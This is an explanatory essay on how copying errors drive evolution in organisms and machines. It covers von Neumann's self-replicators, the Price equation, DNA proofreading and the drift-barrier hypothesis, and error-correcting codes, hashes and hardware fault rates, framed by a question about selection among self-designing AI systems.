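# Copying errors in machines and organisms, and how they shape the evolution of machine populations

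## What a replicator needs in order to evolve

A replicator, in the broad sense, is any organism, program or machine that causes copies of itself to exist, such as a bacterium, a tree or a computer worm. Organisms pass on a genome, which they copy with occasional errors, and those errors supply much of the variation that natural selection acts on. A machine that passes on a digital file can check and repair each copy until almost no errors survive.

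The difference is relevant to artificial intelligence. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) notes that several writers worry that selection among AI systems could favour traits harmful to people. How much this concern depends on copying errors depends on what a replicator needs in order to evolve.

### Description and body

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-replicating machines in the late 1940s. He started from a puzzle that he described in lectures, which Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, since it needs both a complete plan of the product and the means to carry it out, so one would expect machines that build machines to get simpler with each generation. Yet organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over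 long periods their descendants have become more so. The need for a plan also seems to lead to an infinite regress. If a machine must hold a full plan of its offspring, and the offspring holds a plan too, the plan seems to need a plan of itself inside it.

His way out appears in von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of 1948. Imagine a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. In it sits a machine with three units:

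- a builder, which reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts;
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a control unit, which makes the builder work, then the copier, then inserts the new description into the new machine and turns the result loose.

When this machine is given a description of its own builder, copier and control unit, it builds a second machine like itself, copies the description, and gives the copy to the new machine. It uses the description both as instructions and as an object to copy. This avoids the regress, because the offspring gets its description from the copier and not from the builder. The argument is also not circular because, as von Neumann pointed out, the machine exists before anyone writes its description, and adding the description does not change the machine.

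A replicator's *description* is the set of stored instructions it passes on, and its *body* is the working machine or organism built from them. In organisms, the genome is the description. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* compare reading the description to the work of ribosomes, which translate genes into proteins, and copying it to the work of polymerases, which duplicate DNA. Von Neumann devised this scheme about five years before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA. He also recognized that the comparison is imperfect, because a gene probably holds only cues for the growing organism, not a complete plan of it. His design also ignores fuel and self-repair, as the historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* observes, so it proves a point about the logic of replication without showing how to build a working replicator.

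Philosophers of biology make a similar distinction in different terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes Richard Dawkins's version, in which "replicator" means roughly the gene and the organism is its "vehicle". This use of "replicator" is narrower than the broad sense above, in which the whole organism counts as one.

A program that prints its own source code has the same two-part structure, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain. An English sentence can do the same job, given a reader who obeys it:

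> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

The words outside the quotation marks are the body, and the words inside are the description. Suppose a slip of the pen turns "second" into "secnod" outside the marks. Every word of the output is copied from inside the marks, so a reader who can still understand the instruction will write a correct sentence, and the slip is not passed on. The same slip inside the marks appears in both halves of the offspring and in every later generation. If a slip inside the marks turns "twice" into "once", the offspring no longer gives a workable instruction and the line dies out.

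Von Neumann found these cases in his machine. A random change to the builder, copier or control unit usually stops reproduction. A change in the description alters the offspring, with effects that depend on where the change falls. To show that such a change can be harmless, he added a fourth unit that does a job unrelated to reproduction. An error in this unit's part of the description produces offspring that do the job differently but reproduce normally and pass the difference on. The separation between body and description has one exception, which is that a damaged copier can miscopy the description and so turn a fault in the parent's body into a fault in the offspring's description.

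He also held that any error in the part of the description that covers the reproductive units would make the offspring sterile. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp disagree in *Who Needs Genomes?*. They worked in Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves in a shared computer memory, and wrote an ancestor program that decoded its description through a lookup table, which was itself part of the description. Some descendants had altered tables and still produced offspring like themselves. When the researchers put one such descendant's description into the original ancestor's body, that body could not rebuild the descendant, so the code itself had changed. The result is preliminary and the lookup table was very simple, but one exception is enough to show that errors in the reproductive machinery don't always cause sterility, though most probably do.

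Ordinary Tierra programs have no separate description of themselves. Each program copies itself whole, so the same string of instructions serves as both body and description, and any error that the copying process preserves is heritable.

To exclude growing crystals, which reproduce in a naive sense, von Neumann's definition of self-reproduction requires that a self-reproducer be able to pass on changes to its description. The definition sets no minimum on how often changes arise, so even a machine with a flawless copier can meet it. If an engineer edits the machine's description, every descendant inherits the edit.

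### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and parents and offspring must be correlated in that success (heredity). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited list of such conditions. Programs and machines can meet all three, since none requires genes, cells or life.

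The list does not require perfect copying, as Bourrat (2019) notes of such summaries in general. It requires only a correlation between parents and offspring. Copying errors help evolution by creating new variants. Without them or some other source of change, a population of identical replicators stays identical. But too many errors prevent offspring from resembling their parents, so a variant that reproduces well gains no lasting advantage. For example, if a copier gets each digit of a binary description wrong half the time, the copy is a random string, no more like its parent than like any other string of that length, and selection cannot preserve a successful variant.

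Selection needs variation, but the variation doesn't have to be new. A population that already contains several types can evolve for some time even if copying is perfect.

### Measuring accuracy

Four quantities describe how accurately a replicator copies its description. The per-site error rate, u, is the chance that one symbol of the description (one base of DNA, one bit of a file) is copied wrong and not corrected. Cells and computers both correct many errors; machines can use error-correcting codes, which add redundant data for finding and repairing faults. L is the length of the description in symbols. The per-copy error rate, U = uL, is the expected number of uncorrected errors in one copy of the whole description. Copying fidelity, Q, is the chance that a copy has no errors.

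Q follows from u and L if errors strike each symbol independently. One symbol comes out right with probability 1 − u, two with probability (1 − u)², and all L of them with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L.

When u is small, 1 − u is very nearly e^(−u), where e is about 2.718. Raising that to the power L gives Q ≈ e^(−uL) = e^(−U).

A description of 1,000 symbols with u = 0.001 has U = 1. The exact formula gives Q = 0.999^1000, or 0.368, so about 37% of copies are perfect. Roughly another 37% have one error, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. The chance that ten successive copies in one line of descent are all perfect is about 1 in 22,000. If u falls to one in a million, U falls to 0.001, and the same ten copies are all perfect 99% of the time. Lengthening the description to 10,000 symbols at the original u of 0.001 raises U to 10, and only about 1 copy in 22,000 is perfect after a single generation.

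The formula holds only if errors occur independently, and real errors can come in bursts. If the errors in the 1,000-symbol example always came ten at a time, U would still be 1, but only about one copy in ten would contain errors, so Q would be near 90%. U also counts harmless errors, so the share of copies that work is usually higher than Q.

### Selection and transmission

Lewontin's conditions are a recipe: they list ingredients without amounts. *How to Read ‘Heritability’ in the Recipe Approach to Natural Selection* (2015) contrasts recipes of this kind with formal equations that separate selection from other causes of change. The most general of these is the Price equation, named after George Price, which Harris derives for a population of replicators. Let z be any trait that one can put a number on, f the number of offspring a parent leaves, and F the average of f over the population.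 Let z′ be the average trait among a given parent's offspring. Then, from one generation to the next,

change in the mean of z = Cov(f/F, z) + E(z′ − z).

Cov, the covariance, is the selection term. It is positive when parents with high z leave more offspring than average and negative when they leave fewer. E is an average over parents, weighted by the number of offspring each leaves, so E(z′ − z) is the average difference between offspring and their own parents. This is the transmission term, which includes the effect of copying errors.

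The derivation starts with the mean of z in the new generation, which is the average of (f/F)z′ over the parents. Subtracting the old mean, then adding and subtracting the average of (f/F)z, gives an expression that can be grouped into the two terms.

With perfect copying, offspring match their parents, z′ = z, and the transmission term is zero. Suppose there are two types and the fast type leaves 10% more offspring than the slow one, which is to say that its selection coefficient, s, is 0.1. Score the fast type 1 and the slow type 0, so that the mean of z is simply p, the share of the fast type. The equation becomes

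change in p = s p(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

Another way to see the same thing is that the ratio of fast to slow grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. Starting from a share of 1%:

| Generation | Share of the fast type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

In a population of a million, the slow type is down to about its last member after some 190 generations, without any new mutations. The change is fastest when the two types are about equally common, where p(1 − p) is largest. It stops when only one type remains, because a trait that everyone shares cannot covary with anything. These figures leave out chance changes, which biologists call genetic drift. In a small population, the fast type could easily die out by chance early on, when it has few members.

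If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, so it is never negative. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. According to Harris, without mutation, mean fitness climbs until only the fittest type in the original population is left. Natural selection can therefore still act when copying is perfect, but it can only sort the variants already present, unless something other than copying supplies more.

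Copying errors bring the transmission term back. Suppose 1% of the fast type's offspring come out as the slow type, with no errors in the other direction. The fast type then levels off at 89% of the population, where selection adds about 0.9 percentage points to its share each generation and miscopying removes the same amount. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's later, stronger claim, from 1985, that variation, heredity and differential fitness are sufficient for evolution as well as necessary. This example counts against that claim, because at 89% the population has all three but its composition does not change.

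Random errors usually make the transmission term negative for fitness, since most mutations are harmful. But the term covers every difference between parents and offspring, whatever its cause. Von Neumann noted in passing that a machine could include devices that rewrite its description in response to what it has encountered. Harris models AI systems that design their successors, so a child program may have little in common with its parent. In his simplest case, each program designs one successor less fit than itself. Only one type exists at any time, so the selection term is zero, and transmission alone drives fitness towards zero even though there are no copying errors.

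## How organisms copy their genomes, and why their error rates stop falling

When a cell copies its DNA, it makes about one lasting mistake for every 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bases, according to Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk's *Fidelity of DNA replication* (2018). It reaches this accuracy by combining three steps, none of which is that accurate alone. The second and third steps each remove most of the errors that remain.

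### Three layers of copying

DNA has two strands, in which A pairs with T and G pairs with C. To copy it, the cell separates the strands, and a polymerase enzyme builds a new partner for each, one base at a time. The polymerase has a pocket shaped to fit a correct pair. A wrong base fits badly, which slows its attachment, and it usually drops out first. This selection alone leaves about one error per 10,000 to 100,000 bases.

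Most polymerases that copy whole genomes can also remove a base they have just added, which is called proofreading. A mismatched pair at the end of the growing strand stalls the enzyme. The last few base pairs separate, and the loose end moves to a second active site, 3 or 4 nanometres away, which cuts off the wrong base. The end then moves back and copying resumes. Proofreading reduces errors by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Yeast with a disabled proofreading site has 10 to 100 times the normal mutation rate, and mice with the same defect develop more cancers.

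Mismatch repair proteins find mismatched pairs in the double strand after the polymerase has moved on. They cut out a stretch of the new strand, and a polymerase fills the gap. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* measured the effect of this repair in strains that lacked proofreading in one main polymerase. Deleting a gene that mismatch repair needs raised their mutation rates 157-fold on average, so the repair system had been fixing more than 99% of the errors that reached it.

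| Layer | Reduction in errors | Error rate per base afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of base | – | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Proofreading | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Mismatch repair | about 157 times | 6 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The factors multiply because each layer acts on the errors left by the one before. A human cell has 6.4 billion base pairs, so it must add 12.8 billion bases to copy its DNA. At one error per 100,000 bases, choice of base alone would leave 128,000 mistakes. Proofreading at the low end of its range reduces these to 1,280, and mismatch repair at the yeast rate reduces them to about 8.

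This arithmetic uses averages, but each layer catches some kinds of error better than others. Proofreading misses more of the errors that swap A with G or C with T, but mismatch repair is better at catching those. In long runs of a single base, the strands can slip and gain or lose a letter. Proofreading catches few of these slips, so mismatch repair makes most of the corrections.

### Kinetic proofreading

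The physicist John Hopfield explained how chemistry can be this selective. Suppose a right and a wrong molecule compete for the same site, and the wrong one binds less tightly by an energy ΔG. At equilibrium, the ratio of wrong to right molecules in the site is

f₀ = e^(−ΔG/RT),

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. For DNA bases, *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application* puts this ratio at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, far above the 10⁻⁹ or so that cells with a nucleus achieve. Waiting longer does not help, because the ratio stays the same once the system reaches equilibrium.

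Hopfield's *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974) proposed that cells use the same energy difference between right and wrong molecules more than once. After a molecule binds, the reaction passes through a step that consumes fuel, for instance by splitting a phosphate group off ATP, and almost never runs backwards. The molecule then has another chance to fall off before the product forms. Wrong molecules fall off more readily both times, so the second check can lower the error rate from f₀ to as low as f₀², for example from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸. More steps of this kind can add further factors of f₀.

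Without the fuel, wrong molecules could enter the second stage through its exit as easily as they leave, and the ratio would return to f₀. The cell therefore uses energy on every molecule it rejects, including some right ones. Proofreading also takes time, because the product has to wait while wrong molecules fall off. An enzyme that proofreads this way must use more ATP than its finished products account for. Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues tested this in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle* (1976) by measuring how much ATP an enzyme used for each amino acid it attached to its carrier molecule.

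Greater accuracy does not always require more time or energy, however. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that speed, accuracy and energy use trade off against one another only at the limits set by a system's reaction rates. Short of those limits, a change can improve one without worsening the others.

### Measured error rates

Biologists measure mutation rates in microbes by starting many identical lines and repeatedly regrowing each from a single cell. This gives selection little chance to remove mutations, so nearly all of them accumulate, and biologists count them by sequencing the genomes at the end. In large animals, they compare the genomes of parents and offspring.

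| Replicator | u, errors per base | L, bases | U, errors per copy | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical RNA virus | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10,000 | about 0.1 | one infected cell |
| *E. coli* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 million | 0.0009 | one cell division |
| *Paramecium* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 70 million | 0.0014 | one cell division |
| Human | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 billion | 37 | one generation |

The virus row gives only orders of magnitude, since rates in RNA viruses differ by a factor of ten or more. Most of these viruses have no proofreading. The *E. coli* rate follows from an estimate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ errors per copy of the functional genome, which is nearly the whole genome in this bacterium (Liu and Zhang, 2021, *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*). *Paramecium Genetics, Genomics, and Evolution* gives the rate for *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond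 organism, and *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, gives the human rate. *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium*, has the lowest rate on record, 7.6 × 10⁻¹².

About 999 in 1,000 *E. coli* copies are perfect. A human egg or sperm carries about 37 new mutations on average (U = 37), so the chance of a perfect copy is about 10⁻¹⁶, and in practice none is perfect. A child gets roughly 75 new mutations from its two parents. The human figure looks worse partly because it includes errors from many cell divisions and chemical damage to the DNA between them.

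Most human mutations have no effect on fitness, a tiny fraction help and a larger number do harm, according to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026). The harmful share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much of the genome affects fitness. Lynch (2016) compares estimates of the amount of DNA under selection with the amount that codes for proteins, and gives ratios of 0.8 in yeast, 1.1 in nematode worms, 3.3 in fruit flies and 5.8 in humans. Liu and Zhang put the number of errors in the functional part of the human genome at 2.9 per copy, about 8% of all errors, and some of those will also be harmless.

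A single mutation usually has a small effect. Liu and Zhang's yeast lines, which lacked a mismatch repair gene, picked up 879 mutations each on average and grew 41% more slowly. That comes to about 0.06% per mutation, although growth in a laboratory is only one part of fitness.

### Why selection lowers the mutation rate

Some gene variants change the mutation rate itself. A *mutator* raises it, for example by damaging a repair protein, and an *antimutator* lowers it. Even a mutator that does no direct harm tends to become rarer, because its carriers accumulate more harmful mutations than their competitors. Lynch, following the geneticist Motoo Kimura, gives its disadvantage as

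s_m = ΔU_D × s × t.

Here ΔU_D is the number of extra harmful mutations per copy, s is how much each one reduces fitness, and t is the average number of generations that a new mutation stays with the mutator that caused it.

In an asexual population, a harmful mutation that reduces fitness by s stays with the mutator that caused it until selection removes it, which takes about 1/s generations. A milder mutation does less harm in each generation but lasts proportionally longer, so s cancels and the mutator's disadvantage is ΔU_D, the amount by which it raises the harmful mutation rate. In a sexual population, reshuffling usually separates the mutation from the mutator after about two generations, so the disadvantage is only 2s × ΔU_D. Because s averages less than 0.1, sex weakens selection against mutators by at least 80%.

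Selection sometimes raises the error rate instead. In an asexual population, a mutator that produces a very useful mutation can spread along with it. Lafond and colleagues describe an *E. coli* population in a long-running experiment that acquired a mutator after about 25,000 generations, which raised its mutation rate 150-fold. Within about another 10,000 generations, two antimutators had appeared, each halving the rate. Because useful mutations are much rarer than harmful ones, selection should mostly push error rates down over long periods. Biologists disagree about what stops the decline.

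### The cost of fidelity

According to one explanation, error rates stop falling because a cell that checks its DNA more thoroughly uses more energy or takes longer to divide. Selection stops favouring more accurate copying when these disadvantages outweigh the benefit of fewer mutations.

The best evidence that copying accuracy trades off against other traits comes from RNA viruses, which Lafond and colleagues consider the only well-supported examples so far. They cite work that found a trade-off between accuracy and fitness in eight variants of vesicular stomatitis virus, each with one change in its polymerase. In HIV, more accurate copying enzymes work more slowly.

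Lynch gives several reasons to doubt this for cells. Copying the genome generally takes less than 1% of a cell's energy, and proofreading uses only a small part of that. Cells copy DNA more than ten times faster than they transcribe genes into RNA, so copying probably does not limit how quickly they divide. Bacteria with larger genomes do not take longer to divide.

Cells could also copy more accurately than they do. In the evolution experiments reported in *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, bacterial populations without mismatch repair quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* mentions two heat-loving microbes with one-fifth the usual microbial mutation rate, and interprets this as a sign of balance between the need for accuracy and its drawbacks. But the lower rates alone do not show what drawbacks the extra accuracy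 has for these two species.

### The drift barrier

Lynch's own explanation is the *drift-barrier hypothesis*. It depends on the effective population size, N_e, which is the size of an idealized population with as much genetic drift as the real one. N_e is usually far smaller than the actual number of individuals. Liu and Zhang use an N_e of 10,000 for humans and 400 million for *E. coli*. When a variant's advantage is smaller than about 1/N_e, whether it spreads or disappears depends almost entirely on chance.

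Each improvement in copying leaves fewer errors for the next one to remove. Suppose an asexual population starts with 0.001 harmful mutations per copy and each antimutator halves the rate. The first raises fitness by 0.0005, the second by half as much, and the tenth by only about one part in a million. If the effective population size (N_e) is a million, selection can no longer reliably favour the tenth. Mutators, which raise the error rate, also keep arising, because there are more ways to damage a repair protein than to improve it. The error rate settles where selection removes mutators as fast as they arise.

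Lynch models this as a series of small steps up and down in accuracy. For an asexual organism with one copy of its genome, his model puts the most likely harmful mutation rate at about

U_D = ln(b) / (2 N_e λ),

where b is how many times more often mutations worsen accuracy than improve it, and λ is the proportional change in error rate per step. If b is 10, each step is 1% and N_e is 400 million, U_D comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

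The main prediction is that larger populations have lower error rates, and this holds across distantly related groups of organisms. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) reported that rates fall as N_e rises and as the amount of coding DNA rises. Using more species, Lynch found that the mutation rate in protein-coding DNA is inversely proportional to N_e to the power 0.74, and that N_e accounts for 86% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The theory predicts a power of 1, and counting the functional DNA outside genes would bring the observed value closer to that. In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (2016), Sung, Ackerman and colleagues found a similar inverse relationship for insertions and deletions in 14 species.

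Researchers can test this in yeast without comparing very different organisms. Budding yeast lives mostly with two copies of its genome per cell, and fission yeast mostly with one. Lafond and colleagues report that each copies its genome more accurately in its usual state, as expected if selection can best improve the machinery that cells use most.

### Objections to the drift barrier

Among 55 vertebrate species, mutation rates fall as N_e rises, but N_e may not be the cause, because species with small populations also tend to live longer and breed later. In a 2026 study reviewed by Lafond and colleagues, Weinstein and Roy separated the effects of generation time and N_e. They found that generation time affected the mutation rate and N_e had no independent effect.

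Rates per generation are also surprisingly similar across animals, nearly all between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per base. De Manuel and colleagues discuss a revised drift-barrier model that could explain this. In this model, a mutator that adds errors every year does more damage per generation in a long-lived species, which offsets the stronger drift in that species' smaller population.

*Tetrahymena* and *Paramecium* look like another exception, since they sometimes reproduce sexually and sex should weaken selection for accuracy. Each cell keeps an inactive copy of the genome for sexual reproduction, and errors in it have no effect during ordinary cell divisions. These errors accumulate over many divisions before selection can act on them all together. This may explain the exception, because it strengthens selection for each small improvement in accuracy.

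The hardest objection concerns the absolute level of the rates. Liu and Zhang estimated where the barrier should lie in several species and compared it with the measured rate in the functional genome:

| Species | N_e | Estimated barrier | Measured U |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Budding yeast | 1 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Fruit fly | 1 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.19 |
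| Human | 1 × 10⁴ | 0.15 | 2.9 |

The gap between the predicted barrier and the measured rate is a factor of about 20 in humans and 2,000 in *E. coli*. Lynch would reply that the theory predicts how rates change with N_e, not how high they are, because nobody has measured b or λ well. But the barrier depends on b only through its logarithm, so even a huge bias towards mutators changes it little. With b at 10, the barrier would match the measured *E. coli* rate only if a typical step changed accuracy by three or four parts per million. Some exchange of genes between bacteria would raise the barrier, perhaps 50-fold if each harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1%, but that would close only part of the gap.

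Experiments find much bigger steps. Liu and Zhang let yeast lines accumulate mutations with almost no selection, then restored the repair gene they had removed at the start. If normal yeast were at the barrier, nearly all the changes in mutation rate should have been upward. Of 44 lines, 19 had significantly higher rates than their ancestor and 13 had significantly lower rates. In 10 of those 13, the rate had at least halved. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, cut the rate by 42%.

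Liu and Zhang conclude that selection keeps yeast's mutation rate from falling further. That seems right, but the reason need not be that accuracy takes extra time or energy. *PSP2* also helps regulate how cells recycle their own parts, and yeast may keep the gene for that function, with extra mutations as a side effect. Current evidence suggests that drift explains much of the broad pattern across life, but that something else keeps many species' mutation rates well above the drift barrier. Experiments that evolve mutation rates directly, in microbes or digital organisms, would separate these causes better than more comparisons between species.

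### Why neither floor binds a designer

Both explanations concern which variants can spread by leaving more offspring. An engineer, however, can put a better error check into every machine at once, however little it adds to reproduction. In a population of asexual machines with a U of 10⁻⁹ and an effective size of one million, copying errors reduce reproductive success by at most about a billionth (the mutation load, which a later section covers), so no improvement in copying could raise it by more than that. Selection can favor an improvement only if its effect is at least a thousand times larger, so it could not have produced such accuracy in that population. An engineer could still lower U to 10⁻¹².

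The checks would still take time and energy, and an engineer can choose to include them even if they slow replication. Once machines compete, however, selection would favour a variant that skips the checks and leaves 1% more offspring. Accurate copying makes such a variant unlikely to arise by accident, but someone could still build one.

Selection too weak to create high copying accuracy is also too weak to maintain it. In Lynch's model, a population whose error rate starts below the drift barrier slowly gets worse at copying, because mild mutators arise and selection fails to remove them. Machines could decay this way only through copying errors, and with U at 10⁻¹², a line of descent a million generations long has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing any error.

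## How machines copy data, and how few errors can remain

Computer hardware makes errors, but a machine can use redundant data to find them, and then either correct them or copy the damaged part again. Simple formulas for these methods give error rates far below those of any organism. Real machines have higher error rates than the formulas give, mainly because their faults are not independent and because the hardware that checks a copy can fail too.

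### Majority voting

The simplest method is to keep three copies of a file and, for each bit, take the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each copy has a chance p of being wrong at a given bit, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together these come to

3p² − 2p³.

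If p is one in a million, the vote fails about 3 times in a trillion. In a file of 10¹³ bits (1.25 terabytes), each copy would have about ten million wrong bits, but only about 30 would remain after the vote. With five copies, the vote fails only where at least three are wrong at the same bit, and the expected number of remaining errors falls to 0.0001.

Voting at least triples the storage needed. Most of that redundancy is wasted, because voting copies every bit when only one in a million needs correcting.

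### Hamming codes

In the 1940s Bell Labs built computers out of relays and ran them unattended at night and on weekends. Two or three of the 8,900 relays failed each day. The machines could detect these failures but not correct them, so calculations often stopped. This problem led to a more efficient method for detecting and correcting errors, which Hamming (1950) described in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*.

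Machines can detect copying errors with *parity bits*, extra bits that each make the number of 1s in a group even. If one bit in the group flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals an error but not its position. Checking several overlapping groups can locate the flipped bit.

Hamming's code uses seven positions to protect the message 1100. The message goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the parity bits go into positions 1, 2 and 4. Each position number is a sum of one or more of 1, 2 and 4, and the numbers in that sum are the groups the position belongs to. Position 5, for example, is 4 + 1, so it belongs to groups 4 and 1.

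| Group | Positions in the group | Message bits in the group | Parity bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The result is 0111100. Suppose the fifth bit flips, giving 0111000. Groups 1 and 4 now have an odd number of 1s, while group 2 still has an even number. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the error is at position 5, and the machine flips that bit back. The method also works if the error is in a parity bit.

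This takes seven bits, while three copies of the message would take twelve. Longer messages need proportionally less redundancy, because each extra parity bit roughly doubles the number of positions the code can cover. Seven parity bits are enough for a 64-bit message.

The code fails when two bits are wrong. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 become odd and group 4 stays even, which points to position 3. The machine then changes position 3, which was right, leaving three of the four message bits wrong. Hamming added one more parity bit, covering the whole word, to detect double errors. A single error makes the overall count odd, while two errors leave it even but make some of the groups odd, so the machine can report a fault without changing the word. Computer memory often uses codes of this kind, with eight extra bits for every 64.

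### Shannon's limit

Stronger codes correct more errors but need more redundancy. If a code simply repeats the data, the number of copies must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. In 1948 Claude Shannon, also at Bell Labs, proved that better codes avoid this unlimited growth in redundancy. Every noisy channel or storage medium has a *capacity*, C. Some code can make errors as rare as one likes if each stored bit carries less than C bits of the message, but no code can do so if each carries more.

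When each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If 1% of bits flip, C is 0.919. In a block of a million stored bits, about 81,000 must then be redundant, because the block nearly always has close to 10,000 errors and specifying their positions takes about 81,000 bits. The other 919,000 can carry the message. If only one bit in a million flips, about 0.002% of the stored bits must be redundant.

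Greater accuracy therefore requires longer blocks but not a larger share of redundant bits. The proportion of errors is more predictable in a longer block, so there are less likely to be too few redundant bits to correct them. Longer blocks also add delay and computation. Shannon averaged over random codes to prove that good ones exist, but his proof did not supply a practical code.

Present-day hardware gives some idea of how much error correction reduces performance. In *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) designed stronger error-correcting codes for the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in AI chips. With up to one bit in 1,000 wrong before correction, their system kept 78% of its normal throughput, and language models kept at least 97% of their accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning. This design tolerates some errors to save money, but anyone copying a replicator's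 description could spend more on stronger protection.

### Detecting errors and copying again

While the original still exists, a machine can fix a bad copy by copying again, so it only needs to detect that there is an error, not find which bits are wrong. It can do this by comparing the *hash* of the copy with that of the original. A hash is a short number computed from the whole file, and almost any change to the file gives a completely different hash. A 256-bit hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has a chance of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷, of producing the same hash as the original.

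Suppose a machine copies a file of 10¹³ bits with a raw error rate of 10⁻¹² per bit. Each copy will have ten wrong bits on average (U = 10). If the machine checks each copy against a single hash of the whole file, it will reject nearly all of them and need about 22,000 attempts to get a perfect one.

The machine can avoid this by dividing the file into 10,000 blocks and giving each its own hash. A block of a billion bits has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, so about ten blocks fail and the machine copies those again. The hashes make the file longer by less than one part in a million. The expected number of undetected errors is about ten times 2⁻²⁵⁶, so U falls to about 10⁻⁷⁶.

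That number holds only if the machine computes and compares the hashes perfectly, which no hardware does. It shows only that the hash itself will not be the part most likely to fail.

### Errors in storage

Data can also change while it sits in storage. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out what happens to a stored bit that has a chance ε of flipping in each cycle of the machine. After s cycles, the chance that it is still right is

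½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s.

However small ε is, this approaches ½, so the bit eventually becomes little better than a coin toss. In a follow-up to this work, Gács (1986) wrote that stored information decays and a machine must actively maintain it.

Extra copies slow the decay, but they help much more if the machine compares and repairs them regularly, which engineers call *scrubbing*. Suppose a machine keeps three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per year. What remains wrong after a century depends on how often it repairs them:

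| Repairs | Share of bits wrong after 100 years |
|---|---|
| None until the end | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Every year | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Every day | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The vote fails only if two copies go wrong at the same bit between repairs, and frequent repairs leave little time for that.

Without scrubbing, an error stays hidden until someone reads the data. Baker, Shah and colleagues point out in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that this makes rarely used files especially vulnerable. They cite an estimate that silent faults in blocks of data are five times as common as whole-disk failures.

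The large studies of disk errors are old. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarizes two of them. In 2008 the storage company NetApp reported over 400,000 checksum mismatches (a checksum is similar to a hash but simpler) on 1.53 million drives over 41 months. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which only scrubbing found. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 machines and found 128 megabytes of permanent corruption.

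At CERN's rate, a file of 10¹³ bits would have about 13,000 wrong bits on average, far more than the ten in the example above. But CERN counted only 500 errors, and if these account for all the damage, each spoiled about 256 kilobytes, and more than 99% of files of this size would have no errors. A Hamming code could not correct a burst of errors that large, but a hash would detect it as easily as a single wrong bit.

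### Error rates in memory and processors

*RangeGuard* (2026) gives more recent figures for memory. ByteDance found an average of 0.07 errors per device per month in the ordinary memory of 100,000 servers, while Huawei found 35 in the high-bandwidth memory of 15,000 specialized accelerators. Both figures are for memory without the error correction that newer types have inside the chip. Permanent faults may explain part of the 500-fold gap, since one bad component in high-bandwidth memory can produce many errors.

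Other hardware is often less reliable than memory. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of two widely used NVIDIA processors, recorded a memory error every 26,093 hours per server, or about once in three years. Faults in other GPU hardware, including the connections between GPUs, occurred every 800 hours. However, the memory figure omits a common type of error, uncorrectable errors that the GPU failed to keep from spreading.

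The most troublesome faults for copying are those that produce no warning. In *silent data corruption*, a processor returns a wrong result and the program carries on normally. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one device in a thousand, compared with about one in a million for the random bit flips that used to worry engineers more.

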